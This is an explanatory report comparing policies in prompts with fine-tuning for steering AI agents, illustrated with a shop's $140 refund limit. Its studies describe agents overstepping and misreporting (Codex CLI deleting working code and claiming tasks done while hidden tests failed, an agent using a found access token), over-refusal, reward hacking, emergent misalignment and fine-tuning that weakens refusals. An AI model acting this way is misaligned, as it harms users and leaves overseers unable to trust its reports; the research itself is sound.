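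A fairer contest gives both methods the same starting model and the same score to improve. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, did this with a program that rewrites prompts. GEPA starts from a simple prompt and repeats the following steps:

1. Run the system on a few training tasks and record its reasoning, its tool calls and any comments from the scorer, such as a compiler's error message.
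2. Give this record to a language model, which works out what went wrong and proposes a new prompt.
3. Run the new prompt on the same few tasks. If it scores higher than the old one, add it to a pool and test it on a larger set.
4. Pick a prompt from the pool to improve next. GEPA favours prompts that do best on at least some individual tasks, even if their average is mediocre, so that it does not get stuck refining one approach.

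The experiments compared GEPA with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. Across six tasks on the open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average and by up to 20%. It also needed up to 35 times fewer rollouts (scored runs of the system) than GRPO, which used 24,000.

GEPA and GRPO were tested with the same model, tasks and scoring, but GEPA could draw on written comments, while GRPO learned only from a numerical score. Agrawal and colleagues regard this as the point of their method, and a business that has such comments might as well use them. The result still reflects the benefit of richer feedback as well as the benefit of prompts. Agrawal and colleagues also mention that recent projects use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts with GRPO, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

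GEPA partly supports the case for readable documents because its prompts are in ordinary English, while other automatically written prompts can be hard to interpret. For a system that searches for documents in two steps, it expanded a one-line instruction into a long guide that a reviewer can understand, with advice such as to look for missing information instead of paraphrasing the question. The benchmark scores do not measure whether reading the guide would help the reviewer predict the system's mistakes.

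The tasks are also mostly unlike enforcing a refund limit. Four of the six test whether a system can solve mathematics problems or find and check facts, one tests whether it follows instructions, and one tests whether it protects private information when it delegates work. Obeying the refund rule requires restraint rather than the skill needed to get more answers right, because the agent is able to issue the $140 refund but should not. A method can improve skill without improving restraint, or the reverse. If a shop let GEPA rewrite its prompt and scored each conversation by whether the customer's complaint was resolved, GEPA could well produce wording that weakened the refund rule. Reinforcement learning with the same score could weaken the rule too, but without producing new wording that a reviewer might notice.

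### One policy, in the prompt or in the weights

Following a business policy takes skill as well as restraint, because the agent has to work out what the policy requires. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*. They wrote a program that generates policy documents, databases, tools and customer requests, and lets the experimenter set how deeply the policy's conditions are nested. At depth 1, the agent might have to apply one "if" to work out a value, while at depth 3 it has to work through three nested "if" conditions.

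They then compared three ways of giving the policy to two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B:

- The whole policy goes in the prompt.
- The model trains on up to 30,000 worked solutions, each with its reasoning and tool calls. A short code that identifies the policy replaces the text in the prompt.
- Before that training, the model also trains on material that another program derives from the policy. This includes paraphrases, questions and answers, demonstrations of good conduct, and invented cases that exercise the complicated conditions.

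The table gives the share of tasks the agent completed correctly when the policy defined five tasks and training used all 30,000 solutions.

| Model | Depth of conditions | Policy in prompt | Worked solutions | Policy material, then worked solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 | 7% | 98% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2 | 4% | 59% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3 | 1% | 52% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1 | 82% | 78% | 80% |
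| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 62% | 42% | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 53% | 36% | 47% |

Fine-tuning worked far better than the prompt on Qwen2.5, but the prompt worked better at every depth on Qwen3. The policy and test tasks were the same, so the better method depends on the model. Qwen2.5 could barely use the document, and training made up for that, whereas Qwen3 could use the document and did slightly worse when training replaced it.

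Two models are too few to show that prompts will beat fine-tuning as models improve. Both are well behind the current frontier, and stronger models are presumably better at working through nested conditions. But it is unclear why Qwen3 did much worse than Qwen2.5 after the same training (47% against 85% at depth 3), even though it started out far ahead. The best agent for the most complicated policy therefore came from the model that was worse at reading it. Liu and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, so gaps of two points could be noise, though gaps of 80 points are unlikely to be.

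The trained models also had more help, because they learned from thousands of correct solutions while the prompted models had only the policy and any demonstrations it contained. When trained on only 1,000 worked solutions, neither model completed more than 4% of tasks at any depth. Adding material derived from the policy helped most with this few solutions, and raised Qwen2.5 from 4% to 57% at depth 1. A shop with a few hundred old refund conversations would be closer to the 1,000 solutions than to 30,000.

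Liu and colleagues also asked the trained Qwen3 models questions about the policy itself, with a language model grading the answers. With the policy in the prompt, the score was 76 out of 100. The model trained on the policy material and 1,000 worked solutions scored 59. Increasing the number of solutions to 30,000 lowered the score to 13 but raised the model's success at carrying out the policy from 16% to 47%. An auditor who asks a fine-tuned agent to explain its refund policy may therefore learn little about the policy it applies.

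A second test used τ-bench, in which agents serve the customers of simulated companies under a written policy. Liu and colleagues simplified it so that the agent received the customer's whole request at once. Qwen3-32B completed 27.0% of tasks with the policy in its prompt and 23.5% after training on 282 of its own successful solutions. Training on the policy material as well raised the score to 28.7%. These percentages correspond to 31, 27 and 33 successes out of 115 tasks. The best trained model completed two more tasks than the prompted model in a single run, which is no evidence that either is better.

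### Safety policies and switches

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) made a similar comparison for restraint in *Compliance2LoRA*. They tested two small reasoning models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, on harmful requests in categories such as violence, misinformation and privacy. Each category had a written safety policy, and another model judged whether each answer was safe.

Pathmanathan and Huang compared three ways of applying policies to a model. In the first, they put the policies in the context. In the second, they fine-tuned the model on answers whose reasoning drew on the policies, then left the policies out of the prompt. In the third, which they devised, they trained a separate network that takes the policies as input and generates a low-rank add-on for the main model. An operator can switch off individual policies, such as the one on misinformation, and get a new add-on without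 retraining anything.

| Condition | Safe answers, 1.5B model | Safe answers, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| No policies | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Policies in context | 87.5% | 93.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 84.5% | 97.0% |
| Generated add-on | 90.1% | 97.6% |

This comparison also used the same models, policies and test requests throughout, and again neither the prompt nor ordinary fine-tuning won consistently. The prompt scored three points higher than fine-tuning on the smaller model and about three points lower on the larger one. The add-on scored highest on both, though its lead over fine-tuning on the 7B model was too small to mean much.

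Training could beat the policies in context for two reasons, even though the training answers for the add-on came from the same model with policies in its context. First, for some of those answers the model had only the relevant policy in its context, which is easier to apply than the full set. Second, Pathmanathan and Huang added a stage that trained the model to prefer answers written with the policy over answers written without it. This pushes behaviour further towards the policy than pure imitation, which would be expected to reproduce the original model's failures.

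The safety rate also doesn't penalise excessive refusal, so a model that refused every request would score 100%. The equivalent in a shop would be an agent that sends every $12 refund to the manager.

Pathmanathan and Huang also tested the effect of removing policies. They took three policies (misinformation, privacy and sexual content), removed two at a time, and counted how many of the model's reasoning traces still discussed each one. Ideally, discussion of the two removed policies falls and discussion of the third stays the same. When they removed the misinformation and privacy policies from the 7B model's context, discussion of those policies fell by 62% and 41% respectively, and discussion of sexual content fell by 2%. With separately fine-tuned models, discussion of the removed policies fell by 60% and 40%, but discussion of sexual content also fell by 48%, although that policy was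 still in force. The add-on did best, with discussion of the removed policies falling by 77% and 52% and discussion of sexual content rising by 3%.

This looks like good evidence that text is easier to change cleanly. However, in the same experiment, removing the privacy and sexual-content policies from the 1.5B model's context raised its discussion of misinformation by 64%, so deleting one policy can evidently change how much a model discusses the others. The counts also cover only what the model wrote in its reasoning, which may differ from what it did. With the sexual-content policy switched off, the model discussed that policy less, but its answers mostly remained safe, apparently because its original training already made it refuse such requests.

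The switches also make the add-on partly readable, like a document, and partly opaque, like ordinary weights. An investigator could look up which policies were on when the agent acted, if the harness recorded the settings, but could not read from the add-on how it represents any of them. With eight categories, ordinary fine-tuning would need 256 models to cover every combination of policies, whereas one model is enough with a prompt or a generated add-on. This might matter to a provider that serves customers in many countries, though not to a shop with a single refund policy.

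### Training on specification documents

Some developers write a specification document and then train on it, which raises the question of whether the training adds anything to what the document would do in a prompt. The best-known example is OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models on its safety policies. It works as follows:

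1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant safety policy in the system prompt and have the model answer a request, with reasoning that refers to the policy.
3. Delete the system prompt and fine-tune the model on the request, reasoning and answer. The model thereby learns both what the policy contains and how to reason about it.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which the scoring model can see the policy.

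This resembles context distillation, but the reasoning in the training data explicitly includes the policy's content, so the trained model can recall the policy when it is relevant. In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a request for untraceable payment methods for a pornography site and tells the model not to print the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the request, considers the policy on helping people evade the police, and decides to refuse. An investigator with access to the reasoning would see a reference to the policy even though the policy was not in the context.

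OpenAI reports that o1 resisted malicious prompts better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless ones. Those models differ from o1 in much more than this training, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect. OpenAI's summary also does not compare o1 with a similar model that receives the policies at run time, which is the comparison needed to choose between a prompt and training. *Compliance2LoRA* makes that comparison, using a fine-tuning method that loosely follows OpenAI's, but on models far smaller than o1.

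*Specalign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) generates training data from a document automatically. It uses ten short specifications of 8 to 13 rules each, with rules drawn from published specifications such as OpenAI's *Model Spec*. For each one, a planning model devises a way to provoke a violation, an attacking model writes the request, and a defending model answers it. If a judge finds that the answer breaks a rule, the program keeps it as a bad example. It then asks the model to be trained for a good answer to the same request, this time with the rules in its prompt. Training teaches the model to prefer the good answer to the bad one.

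After this training, average compliance rose on all three models that they tested:

- from 0.73 to 0.80 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct
- from 0.89 to 0.93 on Qwen3-8B
- from 0.83 to 0.92 on GPT-oss-20B

Compliance also rose for every specification on every model. Compliance is the average score that GPT-4o-mini gave for each rule, where 1 means full compliance. The test specifications and judge were the same before and after.

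The training seems to work, but the baseline is weak for comparing it with a prompt. Wang and colleagues compare their method with the original model, fine-tuning on general instructions, and four other training methods. They do not say that any of these had the rules in context during the test, so the original model may have scored 0.73 without being told the rules. Pasting a dozen rules into its prompt would be an obvious alternative to training, and the program had already done this to produce the good answers. Scoring the same model on the test requests with its rules in context would have shown whether the training beat the prompt.

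The scores are also hard to interpret on their own, because the judge scores every rule on every answer. One specification includes rules to be warm and gentle, keep refusals short, and not generate erotica or gore. A reply about healthcare funding will nearly always satisfy the rule on gore. Such easy passes may make both the original and the trained model look more compliant than they are on the rules that matter.

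Even so, *Specalign* weakens one of Cho and colleagues' objections to fine-tuning, which is that people have to imagine and write the training dialogues. That work took their team at Samsung eight months. In *Specalign*, Wang and colleagues generated between 277 and 720 pairs of answers per specification, at about four cents a pair. The largest set cost less than $30, excluding failed attempts and the training itself. If a shop can regenerate its training data from a revised policy at that price, the main cost of an update is running the training and checking the result.

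How far such training carries over to new situations may depend on what it teaches. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared several kinds of training on older Claude models at Anthropic. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero in a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. The study compared kinds of training, so it does not show whether a developer should choose training over a prompt. It does suggest that a shop should be wary of training a model on refund requests and then testing it only on similar ones.

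### What training saves

Fine-tuning has no consistent advantage in following rules in these experiments, but it has a practical one, since a trained rule takes up no room in the context. Liu and colleagues report that policy documents in real products can reach about 50,000 tokens, and that even τ-bench's simplified policies account for about 35% of the input. By replacing the document with a short code, they cut the prompt by up to 97.3% on their own benchmark. The 7B model in *Compliance2LoRA* used an average of 2,082 tokens per request with the policies in context, 633 after fine-tuning and 577 with the generated add-on.

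The saving grows with the number of steps an agent takes, because the harness sends the context again each time it runs the model. With a 50,000-token policy, an agent that makes ten tool calls processes the policy at least ten times, or at least half a million tokens. Providers can reduce this processing by storing part of the computation for repeated text, but the policy still takes up context space the agent could use for the customer's history or tool results.

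Compaction cannot remove a trained rule either. If the refund limit is in the weights, it is as available in the third hour of a session as in the first minute, whatever the summary leaves out. A shop that relies on the prompt needs a harness that puts the policy back after every summary. This is ordinary software engineering, and a harness can do it reliably, but the shop has to remember to build it in.

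A model trained on a policy may still depend partly on its context. Liu and colleagues' models need a code that identifies the policy, and the researchers expect a routing system to supply it. If that system picks the code for last year's policy, the agent may apply last year's refund limit. The log would show the code, but an investigator would need a separate record of which text the code stood for and which training run used that text.

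Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that a shop would find it hard to combine the methods by training in the rules that rarely change and keeping the rest, such as the dollar limit, in the prompt. They gave the trained Qwen3 models a prompt that changed part of the policy the models had learned. An untrained Qwen3 with the policy in its prompt completed 53% of these tasks. The models trained only on worked solutions completed none, and the best of those also trained on the policy material completed 25%. When the prompt replaced the whole policy, no trained model completed more than 8%. Liu and colleagues think that training on examples of changed policies would help. Without such training, a shop that had trained in a $100 limit could not rely on the prompt to raise it to $150.

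## Experiments on correcting behaviour by editing the document or retraining

A good correction removes the fault, leaves other behaviour unchanged and is reversible. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025), a study of changing how agents behave in ethical dilemmas, states the first two conditions formally. If f is the agent before the correction, f* the agent after it, and X_E the set of inputs whose outputs should change, then f*(x) should be the intended output for every x in X_E and should equal f(x) for every other x. The correction is reversible if people can restore f.

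For the shop, X_E contains every request for an unapproved refund above $100. Developers can't test every request in X_E or every request outside it, so they sample from both. Testing the requests outside X_E is called regression testing, and means rerunning cases the agent used to handle correctly to see whether it still does.

### Overruling an outdated instruction file

Xu and Wu tested a one-sentence correction on two coding agents. They built 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight modules, a passing test suite, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. In every project the code followed one set of conventions and the instruction file prescribed another. For example, the file might prescribe print() for status messages although every module used logging. Adding the feature required four or five such choices, drawn from 16 kinds that included how to store money and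 how to signal errors. For each kind, some projects swapped the convention in the code with the one in the file, so an agent's general preference for logging, for example, could not decide the result.

The correction was a sentence in the user-level instruction file. It instructed agents to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency. Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol) each worked on every project twice with the sentence and twice without it, for a total of 320 runs.

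Without the sentence, 649 of the agents' 720 choices (90.1%) matched the outdated file and 4.2% matched the code. With the sentence, 91.4% matched the code.

| | Claude Code, without | Claude Code, with | Codex CLI, without | Codex CLI, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
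| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 of 80 | 0 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

Claude Code usually pointed out the conflict and followed the file anyway. In one reply it listed the existing modules as violations of CLAUDE.md, as if the code were at fault. In 20 runs, Codex CLI went further and changed working code to match the file. It removed a median of 198 lines per run, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of the 20. In one of those 17, the agent replaced a fixed list of named values with plain text constants, so the tests could no longer import the list.

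Xu and Wu attribute this to the instruction hierarchy, since the file arrives as an instruction and the code as tool output. They predicted that agents would follow the file even after noticing the conflict, and that an instruction giving the code higher priority would make agents follow the code instead. Both predictions held, but the second would also hold if agents simply obeyed whichever instruction best fitted the case. A more direct test would be to deliver the same outdated lines as tool output and check whether agents then followed the code. The explanation must also account for why Claude Code followed the file less than half the time on choices about money and configuration, even though the file arrived through the same channel.

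The result is strong evidence that a small edit can remove a fault, and anyone can reverse the edit by deleting the added sentence. It is weaker evidence that people can correct behaviour by finding and changing the faulty clause, because the outdated clause stayed in place and nobody had to find it. Xu and Wu see not having to find it as an advantage, since instruction files often go out of date unnoticed. The agents' reports can then help a team correct the file.

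It is less clear whether the sentence leaves other behaviour alone, because in all 40 projects the file was wrong and the code was right. Suppose a team decides to move from print() to logging and updates the instruction file first. Agents following the same sentence would then keep using print(). A team that adopts the sentence should test it both when the file is wrong and when the code is out of date.

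### A rule that one agent read differently

An edit can also introduce a fault on some models but not others. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents a 278-word rules file and had them build features in small web applications for payments, claims, scheduling and access control. For comparison, the agents did the same tasks with no file and with a neutral file of similar length that contained no checkable rules. Dhuri wrote hidden tests from the task descriptions before any run and used them to score the results.

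| Agent | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Codex CLI lost almost a third of its score because two rules conflicted on these tasks. One rule required any operation that a client might retry, such as a payment, to be idempotent, meaning that repeating the request has no further effect. To ensure this, the operation had to require a unique key from the client. The other rule was to implement exactly what the task asked and nothing else. Codex CLI added the key requirement to operations whose task descriptions never mentioned one, and the hidden tests failed because they did not send a key. The other three agents followed the task descriptions.

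Codex CLI passed its own tests because it had written them to match its reading. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported the task complete when fewer than half of the hidden tests passed.

The file had no measurable benefit to offset this. Across all conditions, Dhuri's checking programs flagged 31 possible bugs of the kinds the rules were meant to prevent. All 31 were false alarms, so the experiment could not show whether the file prevents such bugs.

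The study has several flaws, most of which Dhuri sets out in detail:

- Dhuri wrote the rules, the tasks and the hidden tests, and did not plan the clash. The tests encode one reading of the idempotency rule. Codex CLI's stricter reading is defensible, especially as another line in the file told agents to resolve ambiguity strictly.
- Each agent did each task once per condition. Codex CLI's loss comes from six of its 12 applications, and the 11 misleading reports come from only four, because later steps inherited the first mistake.
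- The applications were tiny, with five to 12 hidden tests each, so a single unwanted requirement could fail most of them.
- Codex CLI ran a different model from the one in the registered plan, and Gemini CLI ran out of prepaid credit partway through.
- One person judged all the flagged code and messages.

Another mistake affected the comparison that gave the study its title. Dhuri wanted to compare the rules file with a gate, a software filter that blocks forbidden requests whatever the model decides. But at the three boundaries that involved web requests, the run script left the gate on both in the runs with the rules file and in those with no file. The study therefore cannot show how often the agents would have crossed those boundaries without the gate. They tried in three of 45 runs without the file and two of 45 with it, and the gate blocked every attempt. OpenCode did behave differently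 with the file in one respect, though five runs are too few to rely on. In all five runs without the file, it used an access token it had found in the project. With the file, no found token reached the service, though the gate had to block one attempt.

Codex CLI's failure offers some encouragement for the claim about documents. Its messages mentioned the added key, and some attributed it to the repository's rules, so a reader could find the clause responsible and limit it to operations that the task names. But Dhuri did not run the agents again with a corrected file, so the study does not show that the edit would work, or that it would do so without harming the other three agents' behaviour. Testing the new rules on Claude Code alone would have revealed almost nothing, so a team that runs its agent on several models, or whose provider replaces the model, needs to repeat its tests on each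 one.

### What instruction files change

Adding rules seems to change how agents work more readily than whether they succeed. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four pairings of coding agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 real projects whose developers had written instruction files. The developers' files raised the share of solved tasks by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Files generated by the agents themselves lowered it by 2%, which could also be chance. On 300 tasks from better-known projects, generated files again made no clear difference. Generated files raised the cost of running the agents by 20% on one set of tasks and 23% on the other, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

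Agents followed the instructions in the files, so disobedience does not explain the result. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Agents with instruction files also ran more tests and read more of the project, which cost money without solving more tasks. Overviews of the project, which many files include, did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner.

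*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no gain in correctness on real projects. It attributes the agents' failures to an inability to write the required code, rather than a lack of information about the project. It also notes an earlier study in which instruction files reduced running time and output, so the effect on both is unsettled. Choosing a correction therefore requires identifying the kind of fault. A line of text can get an agent to use uv or send refunds to a manager, but it is unlikely to help with a bug that the agent does not know how to fix.

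### What retraining can disturb

A retrained model can also lose abilities. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, cite earlier findings that longer training and larger low-rank add-ons cause more forgetting. They saw something similar when they trained NVIDIA's 120-billion-weight Nemotron-3.5 to make fewer mistakes in long coding tasks, such as repeating a failed step. The version they released solved more tasks than versions that had moved further from the original model.

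This favours small changes, but they can be lost when a developer prepares the model for use. Developers often merge an add-on into the model's weights, which computers store with limited precision. In the common BF16 format, the values just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so if training raises a weight from 1 to 1.003, it is rounded back to 1. Sandha and colleagues found that merging removed about two thirds of their update, measured by its overall size, and 93% when they merged it into a more compressed release of the same model.

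Their remedy is to round the weights at every training step, so that training optimises the model that users will run. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks, the score rose from 60.7 to 69.1. A standard add-on trained on the same data lost most of its benefit after merging, so a regression test run before merging tests a different model from the one customers will use. The three researchers work for Abacus.AI, which released the improved model, but the rounding is simple arithmetic that any developer can check.

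#### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests even when the training data are harmless. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) traces this finding to work by Qi and colleagues in 2023, and newer experiments have reproduced it. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems made them substantially less safe, though training on harmful material had a larger effect. The loss of safety depends a good deal on which data are chosen. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning audio models on harmless recordings that resembled harmful ones raised the attack success rate from single digits to as much as 87%. The models still detected that a request was harmful but no longer refused it.

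Researchers disagree about the cause. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists explanations based on a few unusual training examples, overly aggressive training settings, or the mathematical shape of the training problem. The paper itself proposes that fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that turns recognition of a harmful request into a refusal.

*Safety Offset Learning* is the closest to what a shop might do. It trains a model to answer harmless requests that it at first refuses, and studies when this makes the model comply with harmful requests too. If the shop's agent were over-cautious and sent $12 refunds to the manager, the shop could make the same kind of correction by training it on examples in which it simply pays. The shop would then want to check that the agent still holds back a $140 refund. *RefusalGuard* aims to prevent this loss of caution by protecting the parts of the model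 involved in refusal during training. It kept the models much safer than standard fine-tuning did, with similar scores in mathematics.

#### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can have a side effect called *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as praise for dictators, to questions unrelated to code. The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

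That comparison suggests that the model treats the examples as evidence about what sort of author would write them, and then imitates that author everywhere. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested this explanation by blocking a pattern of internal activity associated with such personas during training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding the pattern to a model without that training produced misaligned answers. Both results support this explanation, although the rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on which questions researchers ask.

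Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, found that when retraining a model to correct it, rewriting bad examples in the training data works better than deleting them. Epifano trained Qwen2.5-14B on equal amounts of bad medical advice and ordinary conversation, then changed a fixed share of the bad answers. The table gives the rate of misaligned answers to 56 unrelated questions, averaged over three training runs.

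| Share of bad answers changed | Deleted | Replaced with correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Replacing answers also improved the model's medical advice. Half of the data was ordinary conversation, but this had not prevented the problem. This matters because *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that some researchers consider training on narrow data alone unrealistic and recommend mixing in harmless material.

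Epifano also repaired models that were already misaligned. A short round of training on correct medical answers reduced misaligned answers by 12.5 percentage points more than the same amount of training on ordinary conversation. Correct answers to other medical questions worked about as well as corrected answers to the original questions, so a developer may not need to find every bad example.

In an earlier paper, *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice and found that 40 good examples seemed to correct its behaviour. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. Epifano matched the amount of text between the two kinds of repair, so length is a less likely explanation for those results.

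Another approach, *inoculation prompting*, keeps the bad examples but adds an instruction to the training prompts that explains them, much as the security course explained the insecure code. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested it on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Without a countermeasure, the model hacked 49.8% of coding tasks under the prompt used in training. Inoculation prompting reduced this only partially and inconsistently. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model worked, but mostly by stopping the model from learning anything useful. A more selective penalty proposed by the study reduced the hacking and kept most of the improvement in coding.

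It is hard to say how much of this applies to a shop, because most of these experiments used deliberately harmful data, while a shop's refund records would be mostly ordinary. The experiments do show that regression tests need to cover much more than refunds, and that one overall score is not enough. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that a kind of training that reliably reduced reward hacking also made models more sycophantic (more inclined to agree with the user), though this effect nearly vanished in instruction-tuned models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that two models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers can misbehave in entirely different ways, and provides a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately.

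### One fault, both corrections

Unlike the earlier experiments in this section, *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) tested both editing the document and retraining as ways to correct the same fault, though only with small models and a toy task. The agent saw three items and a short request, such as to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and could act or ask one question. The fault was asking when only one item fitted the request. An automatic overseer, whose judgements closely matched those of human annotators, stepped in when the agent made a mistake.

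On Qwen2.5-3B, a line in the system prompt telling the model not to ask unnecessary questions increased the overseer's interventions in three rounds of 200 episodes, from 67 to 80, from 65 to 66 and from 72 to 82.

Retraining removed most of the fault but had side effects. Zavattari and colleagues trained a low-rank adapter on the overseer's corrections and on examples of the agent's good behaviour. The cost of overseeing the agent fell by 78% to 86%. But the agent asked 11 to 14 fewer questions per 100 ambiguous requests, and in 9% to 15% of episodes it repeated a question the user had already answered, which the original model had rarely or never done.

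Training only the layers that seemed to control the decision avoided these problems on Qwen. On gemma-2-2b, the same approach produced an agent that never asked anything, even when it should have. Training all the layers worked well on that model. Across the five models, Zavattari and colleagues could not predict which approach would succeed. They wrote down two rules, and both failed on new models.

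Retraining clearly removed a fault here that a prompt did not, but this is a narrow case. The paper reports only one wording of the prompt, which an advocate of specification documents would have revised. A current model would also probably follow such an instruction better than the three-billion-parameter model tested.

In the same study, the researchers corrected a different fault by changing the context. In 45% to 67% of episodes, agents asked a legitimate question, received the answer and then asked again. The harness had left the agent's question out of the context at the next step. When the researchers put it back, the fault disappeared in both models they tested. Retraining might have hidden the symptom, perhaps by teaching the agent never to ask twice, and left the harness broken. This is a reason to check what the model received before deciding how to correct its behaviour.

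### Correcting the refund agent

Suppose the shop has replayed the $140 refund and found that the agent usually breaks the rule when a customer claims that a manager approved the refund by phone. *ANNEAL* (2026) is a system that repairs agents without retraining them. It locates the fault, proposes a change, scores it, checks it against fixed constraints, tries it on a small scale, and then keeps it or rolls it back. The shop can follow much the same order whether it edits the document or retrains the agent.

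Before changing anything, it should write its tests and run them on the existing agent. They need to include:

- unapproved refunds above $100, with and without false claims of approval, in many different wordings
- nearby cases that should not change, such as a $12 refund, a refund of exactly $100, and a $140 refund with a genuine approval from the manager's queue
- unrelated work, such as looking up orders, answering complaints and refusing harmful requests.

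The shop should keep some cases of each kind for a final check. If 300 independent cases produce no failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such cases is below about 1%.

To correct the document, the shop would then:

1. Save the current prompt, tool descriptions, model version and harness settings together.
2. Add one clause, saying that a customer's report of an approval does not count and that only a reply from the manager's queue does. It should also look for conflicting text, such as a $500 limit in the refund tool's description.
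3. Run the tests. If the agent now rejects genuine approvals, the clause is too broad and needs another edit.
4. Repeat the tests on every model that will use the prompt.
5. Use the new prompt in a small share of real conversations and check the refunds by hand.
6. If something goes wrong, restore the saved version. Conversations already under way may still contain the new clause, so the harness has to reload their instructions or restart them.

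To retrain the agent instead, the shop would:

1. Save the current weights or add-on, the training examples and the training settings.
2. Find examples in which the agent accepted a customer's word, and rewrite them so that it checks with the manager. Epifano's results suggest that this is better than deleting them. The shop should also add genuine approvals and amounts just below and above $100, so that the agent does not learn to refuse every large refund.
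3. Train a new add-on, together with examples of ordinary work that should stay the same.
4. Convert the model to the exact form that will serve customers, then run the tests on that version.
5. Extend the unrelated tests to subjects outside the shop's business, and score different kinds of bad behaviour separately.
6. Try the new model in a small share of conversations, as with the prompt.
7. If it fails, detach the add-on or go back to the saved weights. If the shop has merged the add-on, subtracting it again may not recover the original numbers because of rounding, so it needs the saved copy.

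The shop can try several wordings in the time one training run takes. If none of them works when customers lie about approvals, retraining is worth the extra tests. Rolling back either the edit or the retraining restores the agent's earlier behaviour, including the original fault. The shop then needs a person or a software check to stop large refunds until a better correction is ready.

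## Tests of whether agents follow the documents they are given

A shop that tests its refund agent learns how often that agent follows one rule. Researchers have run broader tests on dozens of models and found adherence ranging from perfect to none. Much of that variation comes from the kind of rule and what else is in the context.

### Many rules and a single request

The simplest test gives a model a list of rules and one request. SpecBench, the benchmark Zhang and colleagues built around their scoring formula, has 103 rules and 1,500 requests across five uses: biochemical procedures, children's stories, programming, health education and travel planning. Each use has about ten safety rules and ten rules on content or format, all of which go into the prompt with the request. Two thirds of the requests invite the model to break a safety rule, often in disguised wording. An answer that breaks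 any safety rule scores 0, and a safe answer scores between 0.3 and 1, depending on how many of the other rules it meets.

| Model | Answers that broke no safety rule | Other rules met | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 93.7% | 82.5% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.9% | 82.7% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6% | 78.9% | 67.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.1% | 69.4% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79.3% | 27.3% | 37.6% |

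GPT-5-chat led with 82.14%, and most models scored below 65%. GPT-4.1 met the other rules as often as GPT-5-chat, so the 13-point gap between them comes entirely from differences in safety. Even GPT-5-chat broke at least one safety rule in about 94 of its 1,500 answers. The safety column should be read together with the one beside it, because the tiny Llama model broke safety rules less often than the much larger one but also met few of the other rules.

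These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. GPT-4.1 also helped to write the test and judged all the answers, including its own. Zhang and colleagues checked its judgements against human labels and against other judges, whose scores correlated closely with its own.

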